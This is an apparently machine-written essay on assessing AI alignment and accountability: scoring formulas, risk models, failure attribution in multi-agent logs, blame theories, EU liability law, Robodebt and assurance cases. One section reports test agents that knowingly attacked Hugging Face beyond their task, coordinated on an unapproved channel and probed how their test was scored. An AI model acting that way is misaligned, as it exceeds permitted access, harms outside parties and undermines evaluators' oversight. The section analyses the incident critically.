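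A more basic problem is that the formula measures change. A county would score zero for safety whether every child stayed safe or every child stayed in danger. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) gives an example with the same problem. A self-driving car that always drives slowly stays safe and scores 0 for safety, while one that drives fast when conditions are safe scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a car that was always unsafe would also score 0.

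Barez and Torr instead take the mean within each path before averaging across paths. Suppose one hotline case ends after a single step that makes a child less safe, with a preference change of −0.6, and another takes three steps that change nothing. Sierra's formula gives −0.6/4 = −0.15, while Barez and Torr's gives −0.6/2 = −0.30. Sierra's formula gives long cases more weight, so an agency could improve a negative score by adding harmless steps to its procedures. Both formulas treat all paths as equally likely for simplicity, and Barez and Torr acknowledge that nobody has validated their formalism empirically.

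Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, avoid the problem with change by scoring the expected final state. They simulate 200 taxpayers, ten of whom always try to evade tax. They score equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality from 0 to 1. They treat fairness as punishing evaders, so the fairness score is highest when all ten end up in the poorest fifth of the population. A program then searches for the tax rates, payments and fines that give the highest score.

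The fairness score would be perfect if the rules ruined every evader, however small the offence. It also leaves out what happens to honest people, who must make up at least 30 of the 40 people in the poorest fifth. A search program makes such gaps more dangerous because it will exploit any difference between the score and the value it stands for whenever doing so raises the score. These measures are useful for getting designers to state their assumptions and for comparing rules under those assumptions, but none yet measures whether a real institution is fair or safe.

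### A multiplier for risk

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from the risk assessments that engineers already use. These list accident scenarios together with their likelihood and consequences. The paper argues that such lists easily overlook how people, software and organisations interact, and adds a variable for "socio-technical alignment", or STA:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

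STA = F(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

Here sᵢ is a scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. The technical term includes how clearly the developers explain the AI system's limits. The human term covers operators' competence and trust, and the organisational term covers safety culture and training. STA is greater than 0 and at most 2, and lower is better. A value below 1 reduces risk, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it.

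Flehmig and colleagues study a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts whether leaking gas will exceed the flammability limit in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. A seemingly safer design adds a monitor for the model and a check on its inputs. In a conventional assessment, these additions would probably count as reducing missed leaks. Flehmig and colleagues point out that they also make the operators' job more complex, and that risk could rise if nobody explains the monitor or trains people to deal with conflicting warnings.

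This is a good warning, but it doesn't require the new variable, and the paper calculates no STA value for either design. It also leaves the function F unspecified. F can't be a simple average, because STA is supposed to fall below 1 only when all three terms are good. For example, scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6 average 0.8, even though the organisation is badly misaligned. Using the worst of the three scores would satisfy the requirement, but better operator training would then not change STA until the organisation had improved too.

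The multiplication sign is also unclear, since Flehmig and colleagues say only that it "indicates interaction". If it means ordinary multiplication of likelihoods, an STA of 2 turns a 60 per cent chance of an accident into 120 per cent. Multiplying by STA could also count the same factor twice, because a careful engineer will already have included poorly trained operators in the likelihood of a missed warning. They concede that the traditional equation can include such factors indirectly, and they say that their demonstration is not a formal validation.

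A company could lower its STA by rewriting a training manual that nobody reads, if assessors scored the manual. To validate STA, researchers would have to score many sites in advance and check whether those with lower scores later had fewer accidents than their conventional risk assessments predicted. At the hotline, the three terms would cover the tool, the staff and the department. Parents would appear only in the list of consequences, and only if the county chose to count needless investigations as harm.

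### Whose reasoning governs

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) examines alignment using institutional logics and doesn't produce a numerical measure. An institutional logic is a shared idea of what counts as a good reason, who has authority and whom an organisation serves. Under a market logic, for instance, people might justify a decision by its effect on profit, while under a professional logic they appeal to expertise.

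Their framework has five parts. Analysts identify the logics behind an organisation's decisions about AI and ask whether it really follows each one. They then examine how the system might disturb other institutions and how the organisation responds to outside pressure. The last part, which turns this into a list of harms, has four steps:

1. List the logics found so far.
2. Match each with its typical risks, such as surveillance for the state or market failure for the market.
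3. Translate the risks into possible harms to people.
4. Examine contracts, staffing and oversight to see which harms are likely to remain.

They apply it to an imaginary university that buys an AI tutor from an outside company. Market logic creates a risk to graduate students who earn money by tutoring. Professional logic may protect teaching standards, because academics sit on the committee that oversees the tutor. But the university has not addressed graduate students' objections about jobs and the use of their past tutoring sessions as training data, so those harms remain.

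The most useful part for assurance is Sarkar and Faik's test of whether an organisation practises a value or only talks about it. They call talk without practice a "hijacked" logic. They look for three signs that a commitment is real: it lasts, it affects core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and it comes with a way to resolve conflicts with other aims. Pandey and Saxena report that Allegheny County recorded residents' views but left its tool largely unchanged. Its commitment to participation would therefore do badly on the second sign.

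The imaginary university shows how easily the test can go wrong. Sarkar and Faik conclude that it really combines market and professional logics, partly because it has signed a long contract with the company. But a long contract shows that the commercial relationship will last, and is little evidence that teaching standards limit it. They also cite the market motive for the purchase as evidence that the two logics are well integrated. A better test would be whether the university ever gave up money to protect teaching.

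An organisation could also pass by setting up a permanent committee with a procedure for resolving disputes, even if the committee never changed anything. Sarkar and Faik present their example only as an illustration. Before anyone relied on the method, several analysts would need to apply it separately to the same real organisation, to see whether they reached similar conclusions and whether the harms they predicted occurred.

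### What to watch after launch

Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, require an observable way to determine how far a system is aligned, using either its specification or its actual performance. For a city's traffic system, they suggest features such as the number and severity of accidents, fuel consumption and average speeds at peak times. Using several features is less elegant than using a single score, but it makes it harder for an improvement in one feature to hide a decline in another.

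At the hotline, which has no single interface to record everything, different organisations hold the evidence.

| Part of the system | Signals to monitor | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Distribution of scores, missing records, accuracy by group | The department and its developers |
| Handover to staff | Overrides, reasons for them, time spent on each report | The department |
| Results for families | Injuries, placements, complaints | Hospitals, courts, the department and families themselves |

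Signals from the model arrive fastest. A daily count of zeros in the database queries might have revealed the fault that produced false scores at the hotline. Signals from the handover can show changes that don't appear in the model's own figures. For example, if scores stay the same but supervisors start closing reports in half the time, they may have stopped reading the files. Neither kind of signal shows whether children are safer.

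Outcomes are a more direct measure, but changes in them take longer to detect. Suppose the county closes 6,000 reports a year and 60 of the children involved later suffer a serious injury. Chance alone could easily move that number between about 45 and 75. If the true rate rose by a quarter, the county would expect 75 injuries, which it could barely distinguish from an unlucky year. In monthly figures, a rise from five injuries to six would be almost no evidence of a change. The county therefore has to act on the faster signals when they look worrying and use outcomes to check whether it is interpreting those signals correctly.

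It also needs a comparison that the tool hasn't influenced. The county could keep hiding the score on a small random sample of reports, as the Colorado trial did on a larger scale. If injuries rose equally with and without the score, something other than the tool would probably be the cause. If they rose only with it, the county should suspect the tool or how staff were using it. But if the score protects children, as it seems to have done in Colorado, hiding it puts some of them at greater risk. A small sample would also take years to give a clear answer. The county would have to decide whether the information was worth the added risk.

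For a general-purpose chatbot, the data are even more scattered. The developer can observe the model, and a business that builds on it can observe how staff use the model's answers, but often neither learns what happened to the customer. Contracts could require the business to report suspected harms to the developer. But someone would still have to contact customers, because many people harmed by a wrong answer will never know that a model produced it.

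### What the law requires

Monitoring duties depend on where a system is used and what kind it is. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House's budget office told federal agencies to keep monitoring "high-impact" uses of AI for performance and harmful effects. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't bind a county that runs its own hotline.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Its rules for high-risk systems, which have yet to take effect, are more detailed. Providers will have to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. Those organisations will also have to monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider will normally have to notify the authorities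 within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 if someone has died.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. These duties suit failures that somebody can date and describe. A feedback loop may have no clear moment of failure, because patrols shift a little each week and every crime on record really happened. Unequal policing might still breach fundamental rights, but nobody can report the pattern until somebody notices it. The Act also exempts sensitive operational data held by police from the provider's monitoring, and those data may be the best evidence of where the patrols went.

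## Who answers for harm, and how it is put right

The authorities learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but the person harmed also needs someone to answer for it. Suppose a supervisor at the Allegheny hotline closes a report and the child later comes to harm. People who ask who was responsible may be asking about causal responsibility (whose action made the difference), moral responsibility (who deserves blame) or legal responsibility (who must pay compensation or face a penalty). The answers can differ. A database fault that hid the family's history may have made the difference, but a database cannot be morally responsible. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

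### Whose action made the difference

Courts in injury cases commonly use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a well-known problem with this test. Lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match. Either would have burned the forest without the other, so by this test neither caused the fire.

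Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get round the problem by asking whether the outcome would have depended on the act if some other things had been different. They then count how many other things would have to change:

Degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a component decisive. A component that was not a cause scores 0.

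Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6–5. Each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

These scores add up to different totals in different cases. The six winners of the close vote have 6 between them, while the eleven in the landslide have less than 2. The scores also depend on how an institution makes decisions. Suppose the county investigates whenever any one of three people raises a concern, and all three miss the danger. Any of them could have prevented the harm alone, so each scores 1. If the county requires two of the three to raise a concern, each would have needed a colleague to speak up too, so each scores 1/2. If a panel of eleven decides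 by majority and all eleven miss the danger, each scores 1/6. An agency could therefore lower everyone's score by enlarging the committee, even if this made no child safer.

The measure also leaves out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's expected responsibility given what they knew, or should have known, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. At the hotline, a supervisor might have good reason to think that in 2 per cent of similar reports, only a visit would save the child from injury. Closing a report of this kind then carries a degree of blame of 0.02. If the file contained signs that should have raised the estimate to 30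 per cent, the degree of blame is 0.3.

Neither number reflects the person's intentions or the alternatives open to them, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgements need both. A supervisor who had staff for only one of two urgent visits could get the same score as one who made no effort to arrange either.

Which causes an inquiry finds also depends on its causal model. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's reaches it first. Both children are causes of the breakage if the model records only who threw, but only Suzy is if it also records whose rock hit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* notes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, and the method cannot settle which model is right. An inquiry into the hotline that included only the people who handled the report could not find that understaffing was a cause.

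### Finding the mistake in a log

Credit assignment should be easiest in systems made up of AI agents, because their logs record every step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the task succeed. If several errors qualified, the experts chose the earliest.

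Even with complete logs, the experts spent a total of 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for language models to find the agent and step at fault. A model could read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. Reading the whole log identified the agent most accurately, at 53.5 per cent, but was worse than random guessing at finding the step. Reading one step at a time was best at finding the step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, of around 100 steps, all three methods almost always missed the exact step.

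Newer methods trace how information passed between agents before identifying the source of a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces a wrong answer back through the steps that fed into it, and looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an action that isn't working. This produces up to four candidate steps. A language model then judges which of them, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

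*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked a film in the table at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The DeFA method attributed the failure to step 16, as the experts had. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions and compared them with their own. Their method gives the model the steps linked to the final result in detail and summarises the rest.

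| Study | Failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built systems | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all systems | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all systems | 66.3% | 46.7% |
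| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, with logs averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different language models, and Luo and colleagues supplied the right answer to each Who&When task while Liao and colleagues did not. But finding the step has clearly become much more accurate in about a year and a half. It is now accurate enough to suggest to a developer where to look, but not to decide who should lose a contract, since even the best method on Who&When is wrong almost half the time.

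One reply is that the labels are partly at fault, since they rest on experts' hindsight. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators insert a known error into a successful run and keep the run only if it then fails. On 300 of these cases, Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time. But inserted errors seem easier to spot. When the same language model simply read the whole log, it found 69.7 per cent of them, compared with 17.9 per cent of the errors in the original benchmark.

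Another reply is that many failures have no single culprit. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. They disagreed about which step had caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that language models score badly at attributing failures because benchmarks accept only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, though a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass.

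Their example also shows why more data won't always settle a dispute about causes. The analysts agreed about what the agents did, but they named different causes because they disagreed about what the agents should have done.

Choosing the earliest error also has drawbacks. If one agent invents a figure and a reviewer approves it without checking, the benchmark counts only the first agent as at fault, although the operator might gain more by replacing the reviewer. The benchmark would also miss what happened in a consultancy where agents stopped emailing colleagues who refused to take part, because cutting out an objector doesn't look like a mistake in the work.

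Attributing failures to agents is more useful for repair when developers combine many cases. Across the failures of one hand-built system, all three of Zhang's methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, even though they were wrong about many individual failures. A developer can act on this pattern, but it would be unfair to punish someone for a particular failure because failures usually come from their role.

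### Who deserves blame

Blaming someone normally requires that they had some control over what happened and could have known what might follow. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that machines that keep learning in use can undermine both conditions. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do after further learning. If the machine harms someone, it may be unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine itself.

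Critics object that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a choice, and that people who keep tigers are responsible even if they couldn't predict whom the tiger would bite. A defender of Matthias can reply that this justifies making the owner pay but doesn't prove that the owner deserves blame. An owner who took every reasonable precaution may owe the victim as much as one who left the cage open, but only the careless owner did anything wrong. The gap therefore remains, but it is narrower than it looked because it covers only harm that happens despite everyone taking proper care.

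Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about people who get too much blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when its speed readings failed, and pilots who had come to rely on automation suddenly had to fly the plane by hand.

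Critics could likewise accuse a supervisor at the hotline of failing to use her judgement if she follows a mistaken "mandatory" mark, and of ignoring a warning if she overrides a correct one.

People in her position do sometimes make inexcusable mistakes, and an inquiry can use Elish's idea without excusing them if it compares the blame a person receives with the control they had. A supervisor who had the file, enough time to read it and real power to override the score can fairly be blamed for not reading it. If the county allowed her two minutes per report and discouraged overrides, most of the blame belongs to the managers who set those conditions.

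In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent both problems by design, using two conditions they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Tracing requires that investigators can link the system's actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Having someone press a button is not enough to meet either condition, and a system might meet both with nobody at the controls.

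The hotline does fairly well on tracing, because supervisors and department managers have named roles. It does less well on tracking, because the model estimates the chance of placement rather than harm itself.

An organisation could meet these conditions on paper by naming an "accountable executive" who has little to do with the system. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control*, partly address this by proposing properties that designers can check. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, so an executive who could not stop it would not qualify. This makes the conditions much harder to meet only on paper, but it doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track when the county and the parents disagree.

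### What European law assigns

The law can make someone pay for harm without settling who deserves blame. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies and public bodies that supply or use AI, and lets authorities fine them for breaches. The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, and it counts software, including AI, as a product.

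The Act calls a business that puts an AI system on the market under its own name a "provider", and an organisation that uses the system a "deployer". A third company may have developed the general-purpose model inside the system.

| Party | Main duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act | Position under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Document the model and inform businesses that build on it | May be liable as the maker of a defective component |
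| Provider of the finished system | Manage risks, test the system, design it for human oversight, monitor it after launch | Liable for harm from defects, even without carelessness |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs | Usually not liable, unless it substantially modifies the system |

A deployer can become a provider under the Act by substantially modifying a high-risk system or selling it under its own name. If several companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then split the cost among themselves. This is sensible when experts can't agree which component failed, because the victim doesn't have to wait for them.

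The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Since an outsider can rarely do this for an AI system, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. Families put through a needless investigation, or people wrongly billed by a public agency, would therefore usually have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

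The two laws also start at different times. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So for about a year, someone injured by a new high-risk system will be able to sue its maker under the directive before the Act's safety duties apply to that maker.

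### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people through a simple averaging calculation. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with earnings records from the tax office. If the records differed and the person could not explain why, the software averaged the earnings over the period and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

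Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no income. The software averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 while claiming benefits. It sends her a debt notice, and she has to find payslips that may be several years old to challenge it.

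Several people or bodies could have broken this chain:

- Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging.
- The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not make clear that the law would have to change.
- The department removed most of the manual checking that staff had done before they raised a debt.
- In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against his decision nor stopped the scheme.

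In a Federal Court case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The commission criticised senior officials who had known of the legal problem or failed to ask about it. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. In 2024 an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

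None of this depends on finding a single culprit. If any one of several officials could have stopped the scheme, each has a responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. There was no responsibility gap either, since anyone who understood the calculation could predict whom it would wrong. The problem was that people who had the power to stop the scheme did not do so.

This is one of the worst recorded cases of harm from automated decisions, and the AI Act would probably not have prevented it either. The Act lists AI that helps public bodies reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

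When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The government refunded the payments, cancelled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. Divided equally among the people who had paid, the compensation would have come to less than A$300 each. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission also heard from relatives of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

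### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 case comes closer to the machines that worried Matthias. While OpenAI was testing how well AI agents performed cyber tasks, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

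METR reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that METR called this a "misalignment incident" because agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A person who wrote that would deserve blame, but blaming an agent does nothing to help Hugging Face. The agent's statement is evidence of a fault that OpenAI needs to fix.

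The agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Both findings point to the design of the test, which gave the agents a reason to study the scoring system and had barriers that did not hold.

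The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not establish until four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It then moved to contain them.

The degree of responsibility depends heavily on what an investigator includes in the model. Suppose any one of the 700 agents could have carried out the attack alone. An agent would then be decisive only if the other 699 held back, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/700. But if working barriers would have stopped all of them, the degree of responsibility for the barriers' failure is 1. An investigator who modelled only the agents would find that each bore almost no responsibility.

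OpenAI is responsible for the barriers and the monitoring, however much of what happened is explained by the model. The company could argue that nobody foresaw hundreds of agents cooperating in this way, and that may be true, but testers isolate agents because they can't foresee everything the agents might do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition should also be easy to meet here, because particular people designed and approved the test.

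The European laws would be of little use to a company in Hugging Face's position. The directive compensates individuals, not businesses, and it covers products on the market, but these agents were still being tested. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release. The victim of such an attack would have to rely on ordinary negligence and computer misuse law, or on a private settlement.

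### Correct the model, or compensate the person

Osoba and colleagues' third question was what redress to offer besides building a better artifact. A better artifact is still worth building, because a corrected model protects everyone it deals with afterwards. Finding the model's mistakes is also starting to take less computation. Luo and colleagues' method uses about 7,000 language-model tokens (word fragments) on each shorter log, while some of its rivals use more than 100,000. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that learns from its failures, the system's accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points more than it did without them. However, Luo and colleagues say they have not tested whether correcting the step their method identifies would make the failed task succeed.

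But correcting a model does nothing for the people it has already harmed. Robodebt gives some idea of how the other remedies compare.

| Remedy | When it came | Whom it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Tribunal ruling in 2017 | The person who appealed |
| Correction of the system | November 2019 | People who would have received debts later |
| Reversal | Refunds announced in May 2020 | Hundreds of thousands of people with averaged debts |
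| Compensation | Settlements in 2021 and 2025 | Members of the class action |

Appeal was the fastest remedy but helped the fewest people. Correction needed no new technology because the department only had to stop averaging, but it came more than two years after the tribunal had explained what was wrong. Reversal helped far more people and was expensive because the department had let the debts build up for so long. Compensation took longest, and the government agreed to most of it about nine years after the full launch.

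This is one scheme in one country, and its harm was unusually easy to reverse because the government had a record of every payment and could send the money back. A county can't give back the weeks a family spent under investigation or the year a child spent in foster care. When a decision is hard to reverse, an appeal needs to come before it takes effect, as it does when a judge considers a placement.

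The most avoidable harm was done between the tribunal's ruling and the end of averaging. Suppose a faulty rule wrongs 10,000 people and 2 per cent of them appeal successfully. If the agency treats each appeal as a private dispute, it corrects 200 cases and leaves 9,800 uncorrected. If it has to check whether a successful appeal reveals a fault in the rule, and reopen every decision made under the rule if it does, one appeal can help all 10,000. Some of these checks will be unnecessary, but the people least able to appeal will no longer have to appeal to get their cases corrected.

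Victims can also be compensated without a long search for a culprit. Since 1974, New Zealand has paid accident victims without establishing who was at fault. A similar fund for wrongful automated decisions would suit systems in which even experts disagree about what went wrong. Critics of such funds argue that organisations will take less care if somebody else pays for their mistakes. To discourage this, the fund could charge each organisation according to the harm its decisions had caused in earlier years. The fund would still need to establish that a decision was wrong, but not which person or component was to blame.

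In the hotline case, money and an apology would not undo all the harm of a needless investigation. The investigation stays on file, where it could raise the family's score the next time someone calls and contribute to another investigation. The county would also have to mark it as a mistake and keep it out of later scores.

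## What can be certified, and how regulators could learn

Unlike compensation, which comes after a wrong decision, certification should give people grounds for confidence beforehand. How much confidence depends on what is certified. Osoba and colleagues describe the hotline's model, which people often overrode, as "certified" to be more accurate than the county's earlier practice. The certificate may have been correct, because it covered only the model and the problem was how people used it.

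### What present schemes certify

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with products. From December 2027, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a system for a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or deciding who gets public benefits. The assessment checks the system against requirements on data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, among others. For most listed uses, the provider does the assessment and declares conformity itself, without third-party certification. AI in products such as medical devices, for which the duties start in August 2028, more often needs an independent assessor.

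Suppose a European agency bought a tool like Allegheny's and the Act treated it as high-risk. The assessment could show that the provider had designed the tool so that a supervisor could override it, but not whether supervisors had time to override it. The Act also requires public bodies to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems, describing how staff will use the system, who might be harmed and what the agency will do about it. This document comes closest to covering the model, the staff and the institution together, but the agency writes it about itself before most of the evidence exists, and no assessor has to certify that it is right.

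ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, an organisation needs policies, named responsibilities, internal audits and a procedure for assessing the impact of its systems. Allegheny County's human services department could apply, and the certificate would cover its staff as well as its software. It would show that the department had a procedure for checking whether the hotline harmed poor families, but not what the procedure had found.

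Other laws focus on the developer, such as Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, gives some idea of what an auditor might examine at a large developer. It covers the company's most capable models and concentrates on catastrophic and "systemic" risks. It would probably not cover an agency's use of one of those models to treat families unfairly.

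| Scheme | Object | What it could show about a hotline | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | The tool as sold | The tool meets set requirements | How supervisors use the score |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The agency's management of AI | The agency looks for harm and reviews its own work | Whether families get fair treatment |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer of an underlying model has passed its audit | What the agency does with the model |

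An agency could collect all three and still have no assurance about the whole system, for the same reason that two fair hiring tests can produce unfair hiring when combined.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's compulsory algorithm audits are the best documented. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and still comply, though it might break other laws against discrimination.

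Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 published notices to candidates. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. So an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

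The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, partly because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches in the same companies.

Better statistics would not have fixed this, because employers could exempt themselves and the city relied on complaints from candidates, who seldom know that software rejected them. Even full compliance would have covered only the tool, not whom the employer hired.

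### An assurance case for the hotline

An assurance case can cover any object its authors define, including a whole agency. It grew out of the safety case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An assurance case states a claim, presents evidence for it and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Defeaters are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument linking them.

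Take the claim that the hotline will treat black and white families fairly over the next year when it screens reports of neglect. The county first has to define "fairly". Suppose it decides that safe families in both groups should run the same risk of investigation, to within three percentage points, and that any family should be able to get a wrong record corrected. The case might then look like this:

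| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The score is equally accurate for both groups | Tests on past reports | The tool predicts placement, which may reflect past bias |
| Supervisors treat similar reports alike | Override records, and a review of files with race removed | The reasons supervisors write down may not be the real ones |
| Safe families in both groups run a similar risk of investigation | Caseworkers' findings, hospital records | Caseworkers may judge similar homes differently |
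| Families can get wrong records corrected | Complaints, interviews with families | Families may not know that the record exists |

Only the first row concerns the model, and it can be true while the overall claim is false. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, the tool was equally accurate in both but gave safe families unequal chances of a false warning. The third row therefore needs its own evidence, from homes and hospitals. In the county, staff using the tool investigated black children more often than white children. That difference counts against the claim unless the county can show that it reflects a difference in danger.

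The county can answer a defeater by finding more evidence, changing how the hotline works, or narrowing its claim. For instance, if teachers and doctors report black families more readily, the county could say that its claim covers only what happens after someone calls. That is legitimate as long as the county publishes the narrower claim, because parents will otherwise assume the broader one still applies.

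The main weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a recent safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers instead treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. On this view, a score of 99.9 per cent on a benchmark is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. An assessor of the hotline should likewise spend more time on the overrides that look hardest to defend than on the average one.

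### Cases about ethics and cases about training

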